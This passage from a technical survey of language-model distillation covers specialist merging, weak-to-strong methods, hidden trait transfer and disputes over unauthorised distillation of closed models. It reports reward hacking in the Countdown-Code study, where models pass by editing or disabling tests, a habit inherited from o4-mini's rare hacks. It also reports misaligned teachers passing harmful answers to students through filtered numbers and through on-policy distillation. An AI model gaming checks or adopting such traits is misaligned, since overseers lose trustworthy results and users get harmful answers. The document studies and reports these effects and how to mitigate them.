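| Merged by SFT on the specialists' text | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Merged by averaging and extrapolating weights | 45.0 | 62.6 |
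| Merged by on-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |

On-policy distillation produced a student that scored 0.4 points higher than the mathematics specialist and 0.6 points lower than the programming specialist. Students taught by only one specialist scored 46.5 in mathematics and 60.8 in programming, so learning both subjects together lowered either score by at most 0.2 points. Averaging the specialists' weights and moving the result further from the starting model requires no training. This method gave the best programming score but lost a point in mathematics.

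Zhao and colleagues reran the mathematics part of the process for Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model. The student averaged 67.1% on four competitions before distillation and 74.1% afterwards, just short of its specialist's 74.4%. This run had only one teacher, so it could not show whether specialists interfere with each other. Neither experiment measured the effect on abilities that had no specialist, and two subjects are an easy test compared with the range a general assistant must cover.

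The merging step adds no information beyond what the specialists learned from their rewards, and the developer has to pay to train each specialist at the student's full size.

### Going further than the teacher

A student that copies a specialist exactly can only equal it. Yang and colleagues found a way past this limit by splitting the usual advantage into two parts. Let $\pi_0$ be the student's starting model. Then

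$$\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta} = \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_0} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}$$

The first term on the right acts as a reward for tokens that became more likely when the specialist trained. The second acts as a penalty on the student for moving away from its starting point. Ordinary distillation gives them equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor $\lambda$, which changes the distribution the student is aiming for to

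$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_0}\right)^{\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the student's target probabilities are the teacher's. When $\lambda$ is larger, the target goes further than the teacher did in the same direction. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability for the first from 0.2 to 0.4. The student's target for that token is 0.46 when $\lambda$ is 1.25 and 0.52 when $\lambda$ is 1.5.

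At 1.25, students of a single specialist scored 48.0 in mathematics and 62.1 in programming, compared with 46.0 and 61.2 for the specialists. The merged student also beat both specialists, scoring 47.7 and 62.0. Stopping too early does not explain the mathematics specialist's lower score, because another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised it only to 46.9, while the student had needed 50 steps of distillation.

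This method also adds no new information. It assumes that whatever reinforcement learning changed would be worth changing more, and it has no way to check this. When $\lambda$ was 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to some tokens having very large log-ratios for reasons unrelated to quality, which the student learns to produce anyway. Responses also got longer as $\lambda$ increased.

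Scaling also helped with a larger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student improved from 42.6 to 45.3, still below the 59.7 scored by its 30-billion-parameter teacher. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, results were better when $\pi_0$ in the reward was the teacher's own starting model instead of the student's. The reward then measures only what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher, not differences due to the two models' sizes.

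### Learning from a weaker model's improvement

If the reward depends only on how the teacher changed, the teacher doesn't need to be better than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, ran with this idea. Reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model, because the small model writes its attempts faster. Their method, Direct-OPD, takes the small model before and after that training, $w_0$ and $w_1$, and gives each token in the large student's text the reward

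$$r_t = \log\frac{w_1(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{w_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the large student assigns a probability of 0.7 to a good token, and reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for that token from 0.2 to 0.4. Ordinary distillation from the small model would give the token an advantage of log(0.4/0.7), or −0.56, and make it less likely. Direct-OPD gives it an advantage of log(0.4/0.2), or +0.69, and makes it more likely.

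The log-ratio also has a theoretical justification. Reinforcement learning often maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy for that objective satisfies

$$\log\frac{w_1(y \mid x)}{w_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The two checkpoints therefore contain the original reward, up to its scale and a constant. This is exact only if training actually reached the best policy, and nobody can recover $\beta$ from the checkpoints. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the student's own KL penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance.

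They used DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as $w_0$ and JustRL as $w_1$. Reinforcement learning had raised the distilled model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after Direct-OPD | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
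| Qwen3 4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Ordinary distillation from JustRL lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 to about 50%, close to JustRL's own. The teacher's score seems to have little effect on the gains from Direct-OPD. With a different pair of small models, whose trained member scored 72.5%, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 10.7 points, only slightly more than the 10.0 it gained with JustRL.

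Training that student took about 4 hours on 8 processors. Another team needed 32 processors for at least a week to reach a similar score by direct reinforcement learning. The 4 hours do not include the small model's reinforcement learning, which a developer without a suitable pair would have to run first.

Yu and colleagues built a closely related method, W2S-OPD, which adds the difference between two small models' logits to those of the student's starting model:

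$$\pi_T = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z^{+}$ comes from the better small model, $z^{-}$ from the worse one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The student learns from this constructed teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation. Adding log-ratios multiplies probabilities by a power of the corresponding ratio, so for a single token the target has the same form as in Direct-OPD and *Learning beyond Teacher*, where a starting distribution is multiplied by how much another model changed.

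An 8-billion-parameter student rose from 17.0% to 51.8% in mathematics when it was trained using two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Ordinary distillation from the later version, the specialist, gave 46.5%, and the specialist itself scored 48.8%. In programming, the student reached 60.9%, compared with 58.7% from ordinary distillation and 61.5% for the specialist.

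The pair doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning. A third option compares a small model's predictions when given a correct hint with its predictions when given a wrong one, so the information comes from whoever wrote the solution. Yu and colleagues also used two ordinary Qwen models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics. The difference between their predictions still raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score from 17.0% to 23.0%, without any reward or reference answer. The student followed a trend from smaller models to larger ones, which happened to continue in a useful direction.

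Some of these gains may again come from reasoning the student could already do. Yu et al. and Yang et al. trained Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. W2S-OPD's best student reached 68.9% on AIME 2024, but Adhinarta et al. measured 75.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model with thinking on and no additional training. Direct-OPD's results are harder to explain this way, since its 4-billion-parameter student scored 72.5% before training, close to what the same model scores with thinking on.

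The difference between two models also reflects more than skill. Hou and colleagues tested W2S-OPD on question answering, using Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters to teach a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The student's share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.2% to 3.4%, mostly because the checker rejected answers with a formatting error. Even when formatting was ignored, the student scored only 34.7%.

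Their own method trains on a token only where the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers and differs from each by a minimum amount. A student trained this way reached 69.0%. However, the filter requires one teacher that is better than the student, so it improves ordinary distillation but does not replace the missing stronger model.

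## What unintended traits does a student take from its teacher?

Developers choose a teacher for its skills, but a student learns from everything that shapes the teacher's output. Some traits are easy to see in the text, such as ChatGPT's confident style, which a student can copy without matching its accuracy. Students can also acquire traits that appear nowhere in the text, and bad habits that appear in only one example in a hundred.

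### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the first of these effects in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
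2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything other than properly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining replies by SFT and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

A student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher based on GPT-4.1 named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). A control student did the same training on numbers from the same model without the trait, so any difference between the two students comes from the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect.

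The researchers also tried teachers that gave malicious answers. Students trained on numbers from these teachers gave more harmful answers, even though the filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Hughes (2026) took the title *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* from one of these answers. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher had the same effect after filtering, while control students of aligned teachers were unaffected.

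Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some related references. Cloud replied, in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at picking out those associated with a trait. A later test in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) supports this. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a trait from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

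In the original study, the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud told IBM that developers therefore need to worry about it only in a limited number of settings. But those settings include merging specialists into one student and restoring lost skills from an earlier checkpoint.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about neural networks in general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output from the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training data.

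The core of the argument is short. Let the student start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

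$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along $\delta$, and it moves closer whenever the trait changed the teacher's outputs on that input. If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, $\delta$ is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's step strengthens it too.

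A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero shows how this works. The model's liking for owls is $a$, and its output on a number task is $a + b$. Training the teacher on owls raises its $a$ to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student trained only to match this number raises both weights equally, to 0.05, and so gains half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's number output were $b - a$ instead, training it to match 0.1 would lower its $a$ to −0.05, and it would like owls less than before.

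The proof assumes identical starting weights and a single small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as a local result that guarantees little once the teacher has moved far from its starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) adds that the student's later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's trait. In practice, students take many steps, and in SFT they train on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's exact outputs.

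The theorem doesn't apply directly to experiments where the teacher is made with a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the untrained student and $\delta$ is therefore zero. It also doesn't predict which traits will transfer strongly enough to change behaviour.

### Which traits and models

The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, from September 2026, used open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original study relied on. It confirmed the effect but found that its size varied widely between models and between preferences. Qwen2.5-7B showed a larger effect than Gemma 3 4B, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with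 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote chess moves, though it was generally weaker than with numbers. Transfer grew stronger as the numbers got shorter, from three digits to one, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

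Transfer depends on training settings too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The system prompt also affected transfer. After training with Qwen's default prompt, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

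But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did observe transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also tested how much teacher and student must have in common, using families of models that differ in one respect at a time. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how large their gains were. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students in this group.

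| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually faint. These were small base models, and the researchers tried many training settings to find any transfer. Ordinary prose may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait transferred between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

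### Drift along a trait direction

Researchers can shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the number sequences the teacher generated. This explanation applies to prompted teachers, which the theorem does not cover, and helps predict which traits transfer. For four of the sixteen animals they tried on Qwen, the vector could not make the untrained model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

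Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, examined how the signal builds up during training. They begin with a preference gap, which measures how much more likely a reply $r$ is under the trait prompt than under $K$ neutral prompts:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt } k)$$

A list of numbers that is twice as likely under the trait prompt as under the neutral prompts has a log-probability gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The average gap over text written under the trait prompt is never negative, because it is a mean of KL divergences, though individual gaps can be. Each example with a positive gap tends to push the student slightly along a trait direction, which is the difference between the model's internal representations of the trait prompt and the neutral prompts. The student's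 behaviour changes if these pushes add up to more than the noise.

An example's gap only weakly predicted how much it moved the student at the start of training, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 across four combinations of model and trait. The researchers then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging would raise the correlation anyway, but the result is consistent with weak effects from individual examples adding up.

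Their remedy is to let the student move along the trait direction only within a narrow corridor. They estimate its drift $d$ from the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of test answers, and add a penalty when $d$ leaves the range between $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\, d-\tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\, \tau_{\text{low}}-d)^2\right]$$

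The table shows how often students expressed the trait.

| Student and trait | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT with corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The penalty barely affected Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it lowered Llama's by about 4 points in the animal experiments. An ordinary KL penalty suppressed Qwen's malicious answers equally well but lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The SFT results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points for Qwen's owl preference, so the averages are rough.

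Building the corridor requires knowing which trait to look for, and Egan and colleagues try to remove this requirement. In their method, the same teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy's weights by about the same amount, while the changes from task skills vary, so they look for the direction with the largest average change relative to its variance. Suppose the trait contributes 1.0 to each update on average, with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 on average, with a variance of 9. The ratio is 100 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill.

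Amplifying the resulting direction made Qwen2.5-7B mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced task performance. However, the method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person still has to inspect the result.

### Reward hacking inherited from a teacher's solutions

A teacher's text can also openly show a bad habit, but so rarely that nobody notices. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the test to accept any answer. The proxy reward is the test result, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, which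 the researchers can check exactly.

One dataset began with 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The usual filtering kept the 15,599 that passed the test, of which about 190 (1.2%) were hacks.

Eight models then went through reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, and two of them learned to hack from the test alone. The researchers trained the other six on o4-mini's solutions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. All six started with a hacking rate near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B soon began to hack, and their rates peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and the smaller models stayed below 20%.

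Reinforcement learning can amplify a habit this rare because it strengthens whatever earns reward, and a hack works on every puzzle, however hard. A model that never tries a hack can't be rewarded for it, but a few demonstrations are enough to make it try one occasionally. Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have learned its method of cheating from its teacher, o4-mini. Nearly all of its hacks disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking by itself changed the puzzle's target.

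With the number of training examples fixed at 2,000, three small models also generally began hacking sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks than when 5% were.

Removing every hack from the teacher's solutions before SFT kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Its true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy the researchers tried. They tested this on only one model, but it was a demanding test because that model had been the most susceptible. A developer who can't remove the hacks from the solutions may still be able to limit the student's hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used demonstrations that included 10% hacks and added a second reward, learned during training, for resembling the demonstrations. The model hacked very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward.

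### What filtering can catch

Filtering worked in Countdown-Code because each hack was visible in a single solution and the researchers had an exact test for it. It also had to happen early, because the students hardly hacked until reinforcement learning began, and testing them right after SFT would have revealed almost nothing. When the true reward is hard to check, a developer can at least look for signs of cheating, such as edits to test files.

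No such check exists for a subliminal trait, because no single list of numbers is wrong. Rewriting the text does not reliably remove the trait either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the trait survived faithful paraphrases and even text that contradicted it. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's reduces the risk much more reliably, but it can make the teacher less useful.

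### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on the teacher's text, so the method might seem safer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this by fine-tuning teachers on harmful medical or sports responses, then using them to train fresh copies of the original model on harmless prompts. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1 8B students, compared with 6.7% for the untrained model and 83.3% for the teachers.

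| Training method | Broad harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation, sampled tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's text with its full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the broad prompts, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than SFT did. In a test with Qwen3-14B, another model removed misaligned responses before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of the student's text, but the student ended up as misaligned as one trained without the filter. The student still learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the remaining text, which the filter didn't change.

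The trait can even appear directly in those probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that, on text that never mentioned bears, a bear-loving teacher had bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

Testing the teacher is therefore more useful than inspecting the text. Ordinary safety tests would have shown that Askin and colleagues' teachers were misaligned, since most of their answers were. But a teacher that shows only a weak trait on such a test may still pass on more of it than a teacher that shows a strong one. When Tang and colleagues changed how a teacher's training documents expressed its preference, some teachers with stronger preferences passed on less of them.

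The same process can also reduce a student's misalignment. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three training methods brought misalignment down to nearly the original model's level, even though the training prompts were not specifically about safety.

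## Can a model be distilled from its text alone, against its owner's wishes?

A company that sells access to a closed model sends its customers text. If the model reasons before it answers, the company usually hides the full reasoning and may show a summary. It rarely shows next-token probabilities. Researchers call distillation under these conditions "black-box" distillation. The standard method, which is also the oldest, is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text.

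### What text leaves out

Fine-tuning on sampled text still minimises forward KL on average, so the text can be used to estimate the teacher's distribution. But each sample gives much less information than the probabilities would. Suppose the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Someone who can read the probabilities learns all three numbers at once, while someone who sees only text learns one word per response. It would take about 150 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the third word at least once, and about 380 to estimate one of the 0.49 probabilities to within 5 percentage points. Long responses make estimation harder because they soon diverge, so the student rarely sees two continuations of the same passage.

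The outsider also can't get the teacher's score for each token of the student's own writing. A closed model can still comment on a student's answer or grade it against a rubric, but that takes a query for every answer and usually gives one score for the whole answer.

### A discriminator in place of the probabilities

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a way to train on the student's own text without asking the teacher anything more. They collect one teacher response to each prompt and train a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. The procedure runs as follows:

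1. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's responses for one pass. Meanwhile the discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a single score, learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's.
2. The student writes new responses to the same prompts.
3. The discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on the new responses, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

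The discriminator's loss on a teacher response $y_T$ and a student response $y_S$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)$$

where $D$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. When the scores are equal the loss is 0.69, and when the teacher's is 2 higher it is 0.13.

To see what this score measures, take two responses, $a$ and $b$, one from each model, and let $T$ and $S$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the teacher wrote $a$ is

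$$\frac{T(a)\,S(b)}{T(a)\,S(b)+T(b)\,S(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{T(a)}{S(a)} - \log\frac{T(b)}{S(b)}\right)$$

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a perfect discriminator's score for an answer is the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability of that answer and the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student does the reverse. A should then score higher than B by log 16, or about 2.77.

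That log-ratio is the sum of the token advantages in ordinary on-policy distillation. In principle, then, text alone is enough to recover the total score an open teacher would have given a response, but not how much each token contributed. Raising the average score also lowers the reverse KL, so one would expect mode-seeking behaviour, and Ye and colleagues saw it in a toy experiment.

The experiment used about 200,000 chat prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. The table shows scores from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with one of its own.

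| Student | Test | Before training | SFT on teacher's text | With discriminator | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Same kind of prompts | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three other sets | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Same kind of prompts | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Three other sets | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same kind of prompts | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
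| Llama 3.1 8B | Three other sets | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 | 49.8 |

The discriminator helped every student, and human raters also preferred the students trained with it in most comparisons. But the test scores fall in a very narrow range. The 14-billion-parameter model scored within 2 points of GPT-5-Chat before training and above it afterward, which reflects the test's limits more than the student's ability. The experiment used chat answers of at most 1,536 tokens and doesn't show that the method can transfer hard reasoning.

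The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the student trained with a discriminator did, but it scored lower, so it had probably copied phrasing more than substance. The discriminator also has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, after about 300 steps the student began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues worked on a related instability, in which a discriminator trained only on the latest student responses can lose the ability to detect mistakes the student used to make and may make again. They filled half of each discriminator batch with earlier comparisons and gained another 1 to 2 points. They also reused the GPT-5 responses that Ye and colleagues had released, so they never had to query the teacher. Once someone publishes a large set of a model's answers, the model's owner can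 do little about who trains on them.

### Ordinary use and unauthorised extraction

Nobody in the current dispute objects to distillation itself. Developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and the licences of many open-weight models let others distill them too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised distillation from the adversarial kind.

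A large grey area lies between the two. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but *The distillation panic*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the rule as largely unenforced. Lambert's own team trained its Olmo models partly on text from closed models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

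The American complaints concern more deliberate, unauthorised access, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) defines to include getting around a provider's identity checks or geographic limits and using false credentials. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that uses it at scale has broken the rules before it trains anything. Lambert would call this jailbreaking or abuse, and worries that the phrase "distillation attack" will taint distillation, a standard technique.

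It is less clear that the practice breaks trade-secret law. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks such a claim is unlikely to succeed, because even a distiller with hundreds of proxy accounts receives the kind of output an ordinary customer could get.

### The allegations

OpenAI made the charge first, in early 2025. It said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

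Anthropic put numbers on its own accusation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, in a letter to two senators described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The last column below converts exchanges into tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each, a rough guess that Lambert made for Moonshot and MiniMax in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

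| Accused company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June 2026) | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

Anthropic matched the February traffic to companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, for Moonshot, the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade responses against rubrics, which would make Claude a reward model.

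On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies above and accuses all six of taking "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

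The agencies infer that last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because the number of queries can't show how much a model learned. They also date DeepSeek's extraction for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but oddly list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the source models.

Moonshot denied the accusations but did not answer questions about how it had trained Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter. After the September advisory, Chinese ministries rejected the charge and said the US had extensively distilled Chinese models, Kobie (2026) reports in *What is AI distillation?* Lambert gives the countercharge some support by describing Nvidia's Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese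 ones, but the Chinese models were open-weight and anyone could download them.

### Can text explain the rivals' progress?

Several researchers doubt that a model can be distilled from its text alone. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, argues that a stronger model's text mainly gives the student a start on reasoning, and that the large gains then come from reinforcement learning, where the model has to train on its own rollouts. A lab without a teacher could sample many answers from its own model and fine-tune on the best, though this would take some extra compute. Beren adds that American labs pay human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese labs could do the same.

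Lambert largely agrees. Generating rollouts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another company's model can't do that part. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on a new flagship model, but he accepts that Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, his team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3.

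The accusation of distillation is hardest to support for Kimi K3. A White House adviser and later the three agencies said that Moonshot had trained it on Claude Fable 5, but Fable became public only on 1 July, about two weeks before K3's release. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said two weeks was too short to generate the data and train a model, according to Dir.bg's *Дистилацията на AI модели не обяснява успеха на китайския Kimi K3*. Lambert also concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably had no effect on K3. Earlier Claude models may well have had some effect.

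Sceptics can underestimate how much a teacher model's text helps. In DeepSeek's own experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on 800,000 teacher examples did far more than reinforcement learning alone. Closed models can also write tasks and grade answers for reinforcement learning. Most likely, text from American models saves Chinese labs time and computing power, especially in subjects new to them, but doesn't account for most of what their best models can do. Settling the question would take two training runs that differ only in whether they include the text, and neither side has published such a comparison.

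### Rewriting the reasoning so that it teaches less

A provider that can't block distillers can try to make its text worse for training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before anyone saw it (*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, 2026). The rewrite had to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning less useful to a student.

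Another model proposed candidate instructions for the rewriter. Each instruction was scored by how much accuracy several small students lost, on average, when trained on the rewritten reasoning instead of the original. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving students below 20% on both grade-school and competition mathematics. Paraphrasing the rewritten text before training, or giving more weight to its informative steps, lowered the students' accuracy further.

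The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the easier problems and 22% on the harder ones. Most providers won't get this gain. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, so the rewriter was correcting the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do that.

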